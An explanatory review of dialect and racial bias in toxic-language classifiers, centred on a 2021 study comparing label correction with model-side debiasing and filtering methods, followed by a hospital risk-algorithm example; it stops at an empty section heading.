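# Relabelling Training Data or Debiasing the Model: What the Comparisons Show

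## How bias gets from labels into a classifier, and where it can be countered

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, and most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the program to match those labels as closely as possible, so if the people who chose them were prejudiced, the classifier reproduces their prejudice. Engineers can respond in two broad ways. They can correct the labels and train again, which is relabelling, or they can keep the labels and change the training method, the model's internal workings or its outputs, which is model-side debiasing. The choice comes up in lending, hiring and medicine, and *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compares the two approaches directly for toxic language online.

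"Toxic" in this field covers hate speech, abuse, insults and rudeness. False alarms are best documented for speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety common among African Americans. Researchers usually compare it with white-aligned English (WAE), the variety of US English associated with white speakers.

### From a harmless tweet to a false flag

In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday", and AAE speakers hear no insult in it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used the two sentences in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* to show how a toxicity tool treats dialect.

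Bias can enter a dataset before anyone labels it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that toxic posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter, so people who build datasets often search for offensive words to find enough of them. Such a search collects both friendly and hostile tweets containing "ass".

The tweets then go to annotators, usually crowdworkers, who typically see only the text, without the author, the surrounding conversation or a note on the dialect. An annotator who doesn't speak African American English (AAE) sees a vulgar word and marks the tweet "offensive". If most of the other annotators do the same, that becomes the tweet's label.

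A model trained on biased labels learns the bias. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 training tweets contain "his ass", that annotators marked 800 of them offensive, and that only 300 really were. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the label the annotators chose. For a tweet with no other clue in it, the average penalty is −0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of "offensive". This penalty is smallest at *p* = 0.8, although the correct probability is 0.3. Training doesn't correct the error because nothing in the data separates the 500 wrong labels from the 300 right ones.

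Last, a platform picks a cut-off, say 0.5, and the next harmless tweet containing "his ass" scores above it. Sap and colleagues saw roughly this in Perspective, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool from Alphabet's Jigsaw unit. It rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

Nonstandard spelling can raise a toxicity score even when a sentence contains no swearword. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) gave the open-source model Detoxify two versions of a sentence. "I can't forget you" got a toxicity score of 0.03, and "Cant fuhgit you" got 0.76. A version of Detoxify billed as "unbiased" still gave the second 0.53.

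### What Sap and colleagues measured

Sap and colleagues looked for a link between dialect and labels in two collections of tweets annotated by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Because the tweets didn't include the author's race, the team used an existing statistical model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE). That model was built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data. The probability of AAE correlated with the vaguer labels, "offensive" in the smaller collection (*r* = 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (*r* = 0.355), but hardly at all with "hate speech" in the smaller collection (*r* = −0.06).

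They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets held back from training. The first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, against 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's false-positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier also made the opposite error more often on white-aligned tweets, wrongly classing 7.9% of them as neither hateful nor offensive, against 1.1% of the AAE tweets. Overall accuracy did not reveal this bias. The first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because so many of the AAE tweets in that collection were labelled offensive.

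The team then ran both classifiers on tweets that nobody had labelled for toxicity, to see whether the pattern held there too. On a corpus of 56 million tweets, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to call AAE tweets offensive or abusive. A second corpus came from 4,132 survey participants who had stated their own race, so it didn't depend on guessing dialect from words. On that corpus, the classifiers were about 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by African American authors. Both comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in either group, an assumption that Sap and colleagues state but could not check.

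In the last part of the study, Sap and colleagues collected five judgements on each of 1,351 tweets, using separate workers for three conditions. The control group saw only the text, a second group saw the text and the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. Asked whether an AAE tweet could offend *anyone*, workers said yes 42.5% of the time in the control group, 33.1% with dialect shown and 30.1% with race shown. Asked whether the tweet offended *them*, workers said yes 26.9% of the time in the control group, 23.2% with dialect and 18.0% with race, and only the effect of race was statistically significant.

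This is good evidence that a label depends on what the annotator knows as well as on the text. It is weaker evidence that the new labels are the right ones. The instructions in both treatment groups told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples, so some workers may simply have done as they were told. About three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have moved the answers. Garg and colleagues add that background on a speaker can also backfire and trigger an annotator's latent bias. (Annotators' own beliefs matter too, as *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found for ratings of AAE.)

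### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Perspective, the tool in the 2019 example, will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Platforms are moving to large language models, including "guard models" trained specifically to screen text. The bias persists in these newer models, though not always in the same direction.

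Older-style classifiers still seem about as biased as they were. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) used a popular open model, toxic-bert, to score 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the standard English ones. Nobody had checked which tweets were harmless, so part of that gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity.

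Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Not Safe for All*, which studied the filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless prompts in five dialects of English, keeping the meaning the same. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of the originals and 32.37% of the African American English (AAE) versions. Random typos, tuned to disturb the text by a similar amount, barely changed the rate, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the increase. Yet the same filter flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in the standard version. OpenAI's moderation tool raised no extra false alarms on AAE, but it caught slightly less of the harmful material, 3.11 percentage points below a baseline of 30%. Machine-written dialect is a stand-in for the real thing, but the results show that a system can also fail a group by protecting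 it less.

Reclaimed slurs, the words a community has taken back for its own use, remain a weak spot. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that a small guard model flagged 52% of harmless uses. On harmless English sentences that merely resemble hate speech, the same model flagged 41%, its larger sibling 26%, and a rival guard model 61%. Size helps, then, but the choice of system matters at least as much. (Two of the three work for a company that builds safety systems, and they ran these guard models outside their intended task.)

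Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compared the outputs of eight language-model systems and Perspective with community members' judgements of 300 posts. For the n-word, agreement was at or below chance for nearly every system. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs tested and almost every hostile use, so its decisions depended almost entirely on the presence of the slur.

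That result has two caveats. Community members barely agree with one another about the n-word either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which collected the judgements, measured their agreement at 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old by now, and stronger ones may well do better. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, which compared models with 1,854 human participants, reports that larger, more advanced models come close to human judgement in context, but that demographic and lexical biases remain pervasive.

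### Three ways data can go wrong

Some of a classifier's bias has causes other than bad labels, and relabelling cannot fix those.

**Label bias** is systematic error in training labels that disadvantages one group. Annotators produce it when they mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive.

**Underrepresentation** is a shortage of examples from a group, and it can bias a classifier even when every label is right. Kim and colleagues showed this by training a filter on standard English alone. Its false-flag rates on dialect and standard English prompts differed by 11.47 percentage points on average. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, the gap shrank to about a tenth of a point, without any labels being corrected. Real corpora can contain less dialect than that. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite estimates that African American Language makes up between 0.007%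 and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets for training language models.

A **proxy** is a feature that indicates group membership indirectly. The Twitter collections have no column for race, but a spelling like "wussup" is a good hint of the writer's race. Deleting the race column from a dataset therefore doesn't prevent a classifier from using information about race. Proxies also spread the other two faults, because an error tied to "wussup" affects everyone who writes it.

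### Measuring the harm

Three measures recur in this debate. All three can be computed from a small table of invented counts for a moderation system that has judged 300 posts.

| Dialect | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left up | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 24 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| WAE | 16 | 144 | 32 | 8 | 200 |

The **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of posts labelled harmless that the system flags as toxic. It is 24 out of 80 (30%) for AAE and 16 out of 160 (10%) for WAE.

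**Equal opportunity** requires that people who merit the positive outcome receive it at the same rate in every group. In moderation, the positive outcome is that a post stays up, and harmless posts merit it. Here 56 of 80 harmless AAE posts stay up (70%), compared with 144 of 160 harmless WAE posts (90%), so the system misses this standard by 20 points. Each rate is 100% minus the group's FPR, which is why Sap and colleagues could treat unequal false positive rates as a breach of equal opportunity. Textbook definitions, such as the one in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), require equal *true* positive rates, which is the same requirement when "positive" means "left up".

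**Demographic parity** requires that every group receive the positive outcome at the same rate, whether or not its members merit it. Here, 60 of 100 AAE posts stay up (60%), compared with 152 of 200 WAE posts (76%), a gap of 16 percentage points.

The measures can also conflict. If one group really did post more abuse, a flawless system would satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity. The first two measures also require labels showing which posts are harmless, while demographic parity requires only a count of the posts that stayed up.

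### Where to intervene

Benítez-Peña and colleagues follow the usual division into methods that act before, during and after training. Before training, an engineer can relabel, filter or reweight the data. Relabelling can mean asking annotators to label examples again with the dialect shown. Filtering removes suspect examples and leaves the remaining labels alone. Reweighting can give harmless AAE tweets more weight than their share of the data. Kim and colleagues tried a method similar to reweighting, in which each training batch drew equally from every group. With dialect at only 0.5% of the data, it cut the gap in false flags from 5.24 points to 3.00, though results varied a great deal from run to run.

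The usual way to counter bias during training is to change the objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict a protected trait, here dialect, from the classifier's internal representation of a tweet, and the classifier is penalised whenever the second model succeeds. They report a substantially lower FPR on AAE text with minimal loss in performance.

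After training, an engineer can still alter the finished model. Activation steering, a recent method, shifts a model's internal signals in a chosen direction while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applies it to language models that turn AAE into standard English, and reports a bigger effect than from prompting or light retraining. The remaining option is to adjust the outputs, for example by requiring a higher toxicity score before flagging a post in AAE. This works even on a rented system whose internals are hidden. But it requires guessing each post's dialect at the moment of decision, and two posts with the same score may be treated differently.

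"Debiasing the trained model" literally means changing a finished model, for example by steering it or adjusting its outputs, but people often use the phrase for any model-side method. That includes adversarial training, which acts while the classifier is still learning from the same faulty labels.

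## The 2021 comparison in toxic-language detection

By 2020 researchers had several debiasing methods that worked on standard language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Xuhui Zhou, Maarten Sap, Swabha Swayamdipta, Yejin Choi and Noah Smith tested whether those methods would also help toxicity classifiers, and found that they mostly helped little. The team got a better result on dialect by changing some of the labels instead, and concluded that debiasing a model trained on biased data "is not as effective as simply relabeling the data".

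That conclusion is broader than the experiment behind it. But Swayamdipta, Choi and Smith had each helped invent at least one of the methods that relabelling beat, so the conclusion doesn't look like wishful thinking.

### The tweets and the classifier

The main experiments used a single dataset, from *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018). The researchers collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in spring 2017 and drew a sample for crowdworkers to label. They chose seven eighths of the sample at random. To get enough abuse, they filled the rest with tweets that contained an offensive word and scored strongly negative on an automatic sentiment test. Five workers judged each tweet, choosing between abusive, hateful, spam and normal.

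Zhou and colleagues dropped the spam and merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic class. That left 86,000 tweets, of which 32,000 (37%) were toxic. This share is oddly high. Founta and colleagues put each kind of abuse at between 0.1% and 3% of ordinary tweets, so a mostly random sample should have a far lower toxic share. Either the released dataset contained more pre-selected tweets than the 2018 paper describes, or the workers applied the toxic labels very freely.

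The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large body of English text. Zhou and colleagues trained it further on the labelled tweets and tested it on 12,893 tweets held back from training, averaging the results over three runs. Without debiasing, it was 94.2% accurate and had an F1 score of 92.33 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets that get flagged. The team identified African American English (AAE) tweets with the same statistical dialect model that Sap and colleagues had used in 2019.

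### Learned-Mixin

Learned-Mixin was the only model-side method in the dialect experiment. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer designed it for datasets in which a shortcut predicts the label (*Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, 2019). In one dataset of questions about images, for example, "2" is a common answer to questions that begin "How many", so a model can do fairly well without using the image.

Learned-Mixin needs two models. An engineer first trains a deliberately crude "bias-only" model that has nothing but the shortcut to go on. For dialect, Zhou and colleagues used a simple classifier whose only inputs were the probabilities that a tweet was in AAE, white-aligned English (WAE), a Hispanic variety or something else. The engineer then trains the main model jointly with the crude one, using a combined prediction:

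*p̂* = softmax( log *p* + *g*(*x*) · log *b* )

Here *p* is the main model's probabilities for tweet *x*, *b* is the bias-only model's, and softmax rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Training compares *p̂* with the label. After training, the engineer keeps only the main model.

Some invented numbers show why this might help. Suppose the bias-only model gives every tweet in strong AAE an 80% chance of being toxic, and *g* is set to 1. If the main model gives such a tweet a 50% chance, the combined prediction is still 80%. When the label is "toxic", the penalty is −log 0.8, or 0.22, compared with 0.69 for the main model alone. The dialect already accounts for most of the label, so learning the link between dialect and toxicity would reduce the main model's penalty only a little further. When the label is "harmless", the penalty is 1.61, and training pushes the main model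 hard towards using whatever else in the tweet marks it as harmless.

The factor *g* sets how much weight the bias-only model gets on each tweet. Training learns it along with everything else, under a constraint that keeps it from going negative. This creates a loophole, because training can drive *g* to zero, at which point the bias-only model drops out and the main model simply learns the shortcut. Clark and colleagues found that this sometimes happened. Their fix adds a penalty to the training objective:

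*R* = *α* · *H*( softmax( *g*(*x*) · log *b* ) )

*H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. When *g* is zero, the bias-only part is 50–50 and the entropy is at its maximum, 0.69. In the example above, the entropy falls to 0.50 when *g* is 1 and to 0.22 when *g* is 2. The penalty therefore discourages setting *g* to zero, which would ignore the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues chose their value of *α* by looking at results on the test data, which they call an important caveat.

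Learned-Mixin is a poor match for label bias because it addresses shortcuts, which can mislead a model even when every label is right. If annotators wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, the training penalty still falls as the main model's probability of "toxic" rises. Learned-Mixin weakens the training signal toward that wrong label but never reverses it.

### AFLite and DataMaps

The other rivals filter the data, and they need no advance description of the bias.

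AFLite, described in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), removes examples that are too easy. It repeatedly splits the data at random, trains a simple linear classifier on one part and tests it on the rest. An example's predictability score is the share of its tests in which the classifiers got its label right. AFLite deletes a batch of the highest scorers, recomputes the scores and repeats until the dataset reaches a target size. The idea is that if a very simple model gets an example right every time, a superficial pattern probably reveals the answer. On a standard sentence-reasoning dataset, filtering cut a large model's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

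DataMaps sorts examples by how a model behaves on them during training. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability that the model gives to an example's label after each pass through the data. The mean of those probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. Examples with low variability are "easy" if their confidence is high and "hard" if it is low. Examples with high variability are "ambiguous". Zhou and colleagues built one training set from each of these three groups. Every filtered set, including AFLite's, had a third of the original tweets and the original proportion of toxic ones.

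Many of the hard examples are mislabelled, so training on them may seem odd. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a small detector to pick out mislabelled examples by a model's low confidence in their labels, then checked its choices by hand. In one dataset, 67% of the examples it picked out were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In another, the figures were 76% and 4%.

But those are mostly scattered mistakes, whereas label bias is systematic. If annotators nearly always mark "his ass" as offensive, the label is easy to learn, and the wrong labels end up in the easy region. The hard region should contain more of the exceptions, such as AAE tweets that annotators correctly marked as harmless. Zhou and colleagues' data fit this reading. The correlation between AAE and the toxic label was 0.41 in the full dataset, 0.53 in the easy subset and 0.29 in the hard one.

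### Relabelling by machine translation

Zhou and colleagues turned to relabelling after reading some of the test tweets and finding many annotation errors. In one tweet labelled toxic, the author complained of being so annoying that "I even piss myself off". To correct labels automatically, they started from the assumption that a tweet in AAE and its equivalent in WAE deserve the same label. If annotators called the AAE tweet toxic but the WAE version looks harmless, the label is suspect.

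The team knew of no automatic translator from AAE to WAE, so they improvised one with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The prompt contained four pairs of sentences from the linguist Arthur Spears, such as "I saw his ass yesterday" paired with "I saw him yesterday", followed by the tweet to translate.

Two classifiers then scored each translation. One was the plain RoBERTa classifier, trained on the original tweets and labels. The other was an identical model trained on the translated tweets, presumably with the original labels, since there were no others. If either classified the translation as harmless, the team changed the tweet's label from toxic to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic (12%), or about 1% of all the tweets. The team then trained a new classifier on the full dataset with the new labels.

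Three of the researchers labelled a random 50 of the 954 tweets themselves and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%. At 84%, about 150 of the new labels would be wrong. The check covered only labels that had changed, so it doesn't show how many of the other 7,306 toxic labels should have changed too.

The published examples include labels the method changed and one it didn't. GPT-3 rewrote "Retweet if you fuck with this!!!!" as "Retweet if you like this!", which is what it means, and the label changed. The label also changed on a tweet in which GPT-3 replaced a reclaimed slur with "guy". But "oh fucking hell take a day off man" became "oh fuck take a day off man" and stayed toxic, presumably because the swearword remained. Most people would read that tweet as mild exasperation, and it contains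 hardly any dialect.

### Results on dialect and on authors' race

Zhou and colleagues measured every version's false positive rate (FPR) on AAE tweets in the held-back part of the dataset. They also ran them all on 12,000 other tweets whose authors had stated their race, and compared how often each racial group's tweets were flagged. Like Sap and colleagues' comparisons, this one assumes that the groups are equally likely to post something toxic.

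| Training method | Share of data used | FPR on AAE (%) | F1 | White authors flagged (%) | African American authors flagged (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | all | 16.84 | 92.33 | 7.24 | 12.61 | 5.37 |
| Learned-Mixin | all | 16.07 | 92.26 | 7.50 | 12.55 | 5.06 |
| Random subset | a third | 16.67 | 92.18 | 8.28 | 13.24 | 4.96 |
| AFLite | a third | 16.84 | 91.94 | 7.32 | 11.64 | 4.33 |
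| DataMaps-Ambiguous | a third | 15.99 | 92.45 | 6.75 | 12.17 | 5.42 |
| DataMaps-Hard | a third | 13.71 | 92.61 | 6.36 | 11.67 | 5.31 |
| DataMaps-Easy | a third | 19.46 | 91.94 | 8.46 | 16.30 | 7.83 |
| Relabelling | all | 12.69 | 91.64 | 6.93 | 10.60 | 3.67 |

Relabelling did best on both tests. It cut the FPR on AAE tweets by about a quarter, which is a lot for a change to 1% of the labels, while Learned-Mixin cut it by less than a twentieth. Relabelling also had the lowest F1, but the test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so a model that no longer reproduces their mistakes will score lower.

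DataMaps-Hard did much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It achieved three quarters of relabelling's reduction in FPR with a third of the data, and it had the highest F1 in the table. Its FPR was about one percentage point higher than relabelling's, which means it wrongly flagged about ten more tweets in every thousand harmless ones. That difference is larger than the variation between training runs, which was 0.2 points or less for both methods. However, the runs all used the same test tweets, so they can't show how much the result depends on which tweets were in the test set.

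The methods rank differently on tweets by African American and white authors. DataMaps-Hard left the gap between the two groups' flagging rates almost unchanged at 5.31 points, though it lowered the rate by 0.94 points for African American authors and 0.88 for white authors. AFLite, which had not improved the FPR on AAE, narrowed the gap to 4.33 points.

The gap can also shrink without benefiting African American authors. Training on a random third of the data, with no debiasing, reduced it to 4.96, which is lower than with Learned-Mixin. But the classifier flagged African American authors' tweets more often than before, and the gap narrowed only because flags on white authors' tweets rose faster. Relabelling narrowed the gap more convincingly, by reducing the share of African American authors' tweets that were flagged from 12.61% to 10.60%, with a small drop for white authors too.

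### Results on swearwords and identity terms

Besides dialect, Zhou and colleagues studied lexical bias, the tendency to flag a tweet because it contains a particular word. They sorted the words into three groups: neutral identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim", slurs and other possibly offensive identity terms, and ordinary swearwords.

Learned-Mixin greatly reduced the share of harmless tweets containing swearwords that were flagged as toxic. The plain classifier flagged 64.72% of them. Learned-Mixin flagged 43.74% when its bias-only model counted swearwords, and 44.55% when it counted all three groups of words. None of the filters brought the rate below 60%. But Learned-Mixin also lowered overall accuracy, from 94.21% to 89.65% with the swearword version and 90.44% with the broader one. Accuracy returned to about 94% when the team restored the bias-only model and used the combined prediction,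 so the loss came from withholding the swearwords as evidence rather than from a failure of training.

The plain classifier's published scores on the 3,236 test tweets with swearwords are only possible if about 250 or fewer had a harmless label. The 21-point drop in the false positive rate therefore spared at most about 50 tweets, while the drop in accuracy added nearly 600 errors across the test set. But if annotators marked at least 92% of the tweets with swearwords as toxic, some of those errors may be cases where the classifier was right and the label was wrong.

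The evidence for slurs is even weaker. Most of the methods have the same FPR, 85.71%, which is 12 out of 14. The other scores in that column also fit a total of 14 harmless tweets, so we can learn almost nothing from comparing the methods on slurs.

Learned-Mixin also did better than the filters on a harder test set of 3,000 hand-written sentences, whose 300 toxic examples contain almost no swearwords (one is "Cheese is made by french people who smell"). All the classifiers did poorly, but the Learned-Mixin versions beat the plain one and the filtered ones didn't. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the filtered models may have had too little training data.

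The team didn't test relabelling on swearwords or mentions of minority groups. The method assumes that a tweet and its translation into another dialect deserve the same label, because the translation should keep the meaning. That assumption fails when a minority group's name is replaced with a majority group's, because the sentence is then about different people. The claim that relabelling works better therefore applies only to dialect. On swearwords, a model-side method made the biggest difference, though it had a drawback.

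### Gaps in the experimental design

AFLite and DataMaps filter the training data and leave the training method alone, so the abstract's comparison of relabelling with debiasing is not a comparison of changing the data with changing the model. Relabelling's closest rival on the FPR was a filter, as was its closest rival on the gap between authors. On dialect, the case against model-side debiasing rests on Learned-Mixin alone. Zhou and colleagues left out adversarial training because Xia and colleagues had reported only small gains in fairness from it, and left a reweighting method for future work.

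Relabelling also depended on the biased data, because both classifiers that scored the translations were trained on the original annotators' labels. They could detect a bad label only when translation removed whatever had triggered it. If a swearword survived translation, the same bias affected the new score. This probably made the method too cautious, so better labels might have had a larger effect. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about relabelling by people who know the dialect.

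The most serious omission is a control in which 954 toxic labels on AAE tweets, picked at random, are changed to harmless. Relabelling the 954 chosen tweets corrects some mistakes, but it also makes AAE tweets as a whole look less toxic to the classifier, which would lower the FPR even if the tweets had been a random pick. For example, if annotators marked a type of AAE tweet as toxic 55% of the time, a classifier with a 50% cut-off will learn to flag it. Changing 12% of those toxic labels at random lowers the share to about 48%, so the classifier stops flagging it. Zhou and colleagues also didn't report how many toxic AAE tweets each classifier missed, which might have exposed a general shift towards leniency.

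A second control would have been to delete the 954 tweets instead of relabelling them. If deletion worked as well, the benefit would come from removing bad examples, and filtering could be enough. The team also didn't try combining the two approaches, for example by running DataMaps or Learned-Mixin on the relabelled data. Their benefits might well add up, since an engineer can both correct labels and change the training.

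Finally, the team relabelled only one dataset. They ran the other methods on a second dataset, of tweets found by searching for terms from a hate-speech list, and the results were mixed. About 83% of those tweets had a toxic label, as did 99.7% of the easy subset. Learned-Mixin lowered the FPR on AAE from 24.76% to 22.86%, with slightly better accuracy. The version aimed at trigger words raised the FPR on swearwords from 63.64% to 72.73%, the opposite of its effect on the main dataset. Since the other methods' results depended this much on the dataset, the results of relabelling may too.

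### How much of the author gap could be chance

The 12,000 tweets by users of known race come from a collection that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar (2018) describe in *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text*. They surveyed participants for their race and Twitter handle, then downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each, 5.4 million in all. The participants included 374 African Americans and 3,182 white people, along with smaller groups.

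Zhou and colleagues picked their 12,000 tweets at random but don't report the split by race, so estimating the sampling error requires assuming one. If they drew from the whole collection and every group tweeted about equally often, about 9% of the tweets (some 1,090) came from African American authors and about 77% (some 9,240) from white authors.

The standard error of a percentage is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the plain classifier, that gives about 1.0 point for African American authors, 0.3 for white authors, and just over 1.0 for the gap between them. The 95% margin is about two points either way, so the plain classifier's gap of 5.37 could be anything from 3.3 to 7.4, and the gap of 3.67 after relabelling could be anything from 1.8 to 5.6. If the team had drawn equal numbers from the two groups, the margin would have been about half as wide.

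The overlap between those ranges makes the comparison look weaker than it is. All the classifiers scored the same tweets, so much of the sampling error affects them equally, and the difference between two classifiers depends only on the tweets where they disagree. On the assumed split, the plain classifier flagged about 137 tweets by African American authors and the relabelled one about 115, a difference of 22. If the two disagreed on 60 tweets in total (an invented figure), chance would typically produce a difference of about √60, or 8. A difference of 22 is much larger, so the improvement over the plain classifier is probably real.

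The lead over AFLite, about 11 tweets, is much less certain. If those two classifiers disagreed on 40 tweets, chance would typically produce a difference of about 6, and 11 is less than twice that. The true uncertainty is larger because the rates also vary between training runs, by an amount that isn't reported, and because several tweets by the same author aren't fully independent evidence.

### The team's cautions and later work

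Zhou and colleagues call the relabelling a proof of concept and "strongly caution" against using it in real applications. GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English (AAE), so its translations may be unreliable. Language models also generate toxic text spontaneously fairly often, so a translation could be more toxic than the original. The researchers recommend human translations and annotation by AAE speakers or experts on the dialect. They also warn that the F1 scores are "not fully reliable", because reproducing the biases in the test labels can raise a classifier's score.

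Later studies have given more support to the finding of bias than to relabelling as a remedy. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) again found that a toxicity classifier was more likely to flag tweets in AAE, but it didn't test relabelling. Garg and colleagues gave the method its own entry in their survey, calling it "dialect aware label correction" and using Zhou and colleagues' work as the example.

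Other researchers kept working on debiasing the model. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained a classifier to rely on the parts of a text whose link to toxicity doesn't depend on dialect or identity terms. They report that it had lower false positive rates than earlier debiasing methods, for both trigger words and dialect, so Learned-Mixin was probably not the strongest debiasing method to compare with relabelling. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) also compared methods that act during training, using several datasets.

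The choice of dataset also mattered in a student project from December 2020, released about four years later as *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025). Iftimie and Zinn tried simple debiasing methods on the same family of models and found that success depended heavily on how they had put the training set together. Repeating the relabelling on other data would therefore be especially valuable, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

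## The case for correcting the labels

One experiment on one dataset can't settle whether relabelling is the better remedy, but the argument for relabelling doesn't depend on that experiment. Training teaches a model to match its labels, even when they are wrong, so a fix applied to the model has to work against that training. Correcting the labels removes this conflict. A constraint on the model can even out the flagging rates between dialects, but it leaves wrong labels in the dataset, such as "offensive" for "I saw his ass yesterday".

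### Practical advantages of a corrected dataset

Datasets outlast the models trained on them. Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers on labels that Founta and colleagues had published three years earlier, and anyone who trains on that collection today inherits the same mistakes. Correcting the whole collection once would help every later user, whichever model they chose, whereas debiasing has to be repeated for each new model. Correction would also fix the test labels, which no change to a model can do.

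People can check label corrections one at a time. Zhou and colleagues could read a sample of their relabelled tweets and judge each change, and anyone who disagreed with one could reverse it. Adversarial training alters millions of weights, which a reviewer can't check individually. The reviewer can only test the finished model, and the test may miss cases that matter.

A classifier trained on corrected labels can also be used without information about who wrote a post. This is an advantage over adjusting outputs by group, but not over adversarial training, which uses group information only during training.

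Correcting the data does require information about the protected trait, but *Fair-OBNC* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses it only at that stage. The algorithm first trains a set of models without the trait, lists the examples where their combined prediction differs from the label, and ranks them by how strongly the predictions contradict the labels. It then works down the list, flipping a label only if that narrows the gap between the groups' shares of positive labels. It stops when it reaches a maximum number of flips, when the remaining contradictions are weak, or when the gap is small enough.

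Relabelling only partly corrects errors. In lending data where women have fewer approvals, the algorithm would change a doubtful refusal of a woman to an approval, but it would leave a doubtful approval of a woman alone. If the groups really did differ, it could flip labels that were right, though a reviewer could at least see which labels it had flipped.

### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

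The main example outside language comes from American healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

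The researchers obtained risk scores, insurance claims and health records for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically nominated patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Lab results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores.

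To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted a patient's medical spending from the previous year's insurance claims, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But spending depends on how much care people get as well as on how ill they are. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer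 and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

Some standard fairness measures would have failed to detect the problem or made it worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the enrolment threshold, so they were more likely than white patients to qualify. A demographic parity constraint would have cut their share of patients above the threshold to about 11.9%.

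### Retraining on other targets

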